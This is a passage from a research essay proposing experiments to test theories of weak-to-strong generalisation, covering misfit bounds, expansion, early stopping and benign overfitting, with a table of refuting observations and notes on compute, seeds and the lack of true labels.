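To test whether imperfect realisability explains why misfit usually exceeds gain, a researcher could give a linear student more and more features by adding activations from further layers. This would keep the set of student functions convex, whereas training the whole network would not. At each size, training the same kind of student on plenty of true labels would show how close it is to realisability.

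The experiment should measure the ratio of gain to misfit. Extra features also help the student copy its teacher, so the difference between misfit and gain could shrink simply because both approach zero. If misfit falls from 0.30 to 0.05 and gain from 0.20 to 0.01, the difference shrinks from 0.10 to 0.04, but the ratio falls from 0.67 to 0.20. A ratio that stays well below 1 even with an almost perfect ceiling and abundant data would count against the explanation.

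The early-stopping and benign-overfitting theories make different predictions about what happens once the student fits every weak label. The gain should disappear with enough training if the early-stopping theory is right, whereas the benign-overfitting theory predicts that it should persist if the student has enough labels and its main features cannot express the teacher's errors. To test this, a researcher would train the student on yes-or-no labels, without the confidence loss, and record its true error when that error is lowest, when the student first fits every training label, and after ten times as many steps as that took.

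Burns and colleagues saw accuracy fall within one pass over the data, but such an early decline does not show how accurate the student is at the end of training. The experiment should include several dataset sizes, since Oh and colleagues predict benign overfitting only above a certain number of labels. If the gain vanishes at every size, even with errors that the student's main features cannot express, that would refute the benign overfitting account for that model.

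Unlike Lang and colleagues, a researcher could estimate expansion from students of other teachers, measure how often labels change under paraphrasing, and publish the resulting bound before training the new student. If the new student's error exceeded the bound by more than sampling error, the estimate of expansion would be wrong for that student. With 100 teacher mistakes, an estimated share of 50% has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the test needs more mistakes than the IMDb experiment provided.

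A researcher could also test the theory by manipulating the neighbours. One training set would omit correctly labelled reviews that resemble the teacher's mistakes, and another would omit the same number of correctly labelled reviews that do not. If expansion explains the corrections, the student should correct fewer mistakes when trained on the first set. Equal numbers of corrections would count against the theory.

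One experiment would vary the number of weak labels, $n$, and measure misfit minus gain, with the models and task held fixed. The misfit bound for regression contains a term that falls as $n^{-1/4}$, so this term should halve at each step from 1,000 to 16,000 to 256,000 labels. A term in $n^{-1/2}$ would fall to a quarter at each step, and one in $1/n$ to a sixteenth.

For a least-squares layer, the decline will probably be closer to $1/n$ once there are many more examples than features. That would show that the term is loose but would not refute the bound, which is only an upper limit. A slower decline would be harder to explain, but it could not refute the bound until someone specifies its constant. The most useful outcome would be a curve that levels off above zero. Only sampling noise disappears with more data, so the curve would show whether noise or a failure of realisability caused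 the excess misfit on ESOL and FreeSolv.

### What would count against each theory

| Theory | Distinctive prediction | Observation that would refute its application | Has anyone looked? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity and compression bounds | The student disagrees with its teacher about as often on new inputs as in training | Disagreement on new inputs above the computed bound | Yes for true labels, by Zhu and colleagues among others; these bounds do not predict the gain |
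| Misfit, regression | Gain is at least the misfit if the student can represent the truth | Gain well below misfit with a near-perfect ceiling and ample data | Partly: Charikar and colleagues found excess misfit on molecules, but with imperfect ceilings |
| Misfit, classification | The same for cross-entropy, with the swapped loss and many heads | The same, with many heads | Partly: Mulgund and Pabbaraju found excess misfit and traced much of it to realisability |
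| Expansion | Students correct mistakes that have correctly labelled neighbours | Removing those neighbours makes no difference | Partly: Lang and colleagues measured neighbours after training, on one dataset |
| Overlap density | Examples with both patterns help on inputs with only the hard one | No benefit when label accuracy is held fixed | Yes in synthetic data, by Shin and colleagues; label accuracy also varied in their language tests |
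| Early stopping | Student error can fall as the square of the teacher's, and the gain disappears with unlimited training | No such fall when the teacher can learn the whole truth, or a gain that survives | In simulations, by Medvedev and colleagues |
| Benign overfitting | The gain survives after the student fits every weak label | The gain vanishes despite enough labels and errors unlike the signal | Partly: Oh and colleagues, on altered digits |
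| Noise filtering with unbalanced groups | Balancing the student's data helps or hurts depending on the teacher's data | The same effect with both kinds of teacher | Yes, by Liu and colleagues, for the direction but not the size |
| Overlap metric | Ranks teachers without labels | No better than teacher accuracy on new tasks with settings fixed in advance | Partly: Xue and colleagues tested eight tasks without that baseline |
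| Pretraining as a starting point | Students fail until their features align with the task | Students succeed on hard tasks without such alignment | Yes, by Yao and colleagues, though alignment was controlled only in simulations |

### Cost, seeds and missing labels

Experiments that train only a final layer need little computation, because a researcher can compute each model's features once and reuse them. A study with five sample sizes, three kinds of error and ten seeds needs only 150 such fits. Testing many pretrained models takes far more computation. The design of Yao and colleagues has 471 checkpoints, two tasks and five seeds, which implies about 4,700 student training runs, and they describe months of computation. It makes sense to settle the details with linear students and then train a few whole models to test the most important predictions.

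Five seeds are often too few. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a difference of 1 point between two conditions takes about 35 runs of each, at the usual 5% significance level and with an 80% chance of success. Detecting a difference of 2 points takes about nine. Using the same data and seeds in both conditions can reduce the number of runs needed.

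The teacher, like the student, should be trained with several seeds. When Jeon and colleagues trained 20 teachers that differed only in their seed, performance varied much more on unfamiliar data than on familiar data. Repeating only the student's training would miss that variation and make the result look more certain than it is.

All these experiments need true labels, which are unavailable in the case that motivated the research, where people cannot judge the answers. Jeon and colleagues offer a partial substitute, a method that first trains the student on examples where all the teachers agree, then adjusts the weight on each teacher as the student learns. In most cases, the most accurate teacher ended up with the highest weight, although the method used no true labels. However, like the overlap metric, the method provides no way to tell when a new task is an exception.

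Researchers can simulate questions that nobody can check by withholding known answers. They would estimate the theory's constants on easy questions, then use the theory to predict performance on much harder ones, whose answers a separate group would withhold until the predictions were final. If the prediction errors grew with difficulty, that would be a reason to distrust the theory on questions that nobody can check. Accurate predictions would be weaker evidence in the theory's favour, because somebody was able to solve every question in the test.
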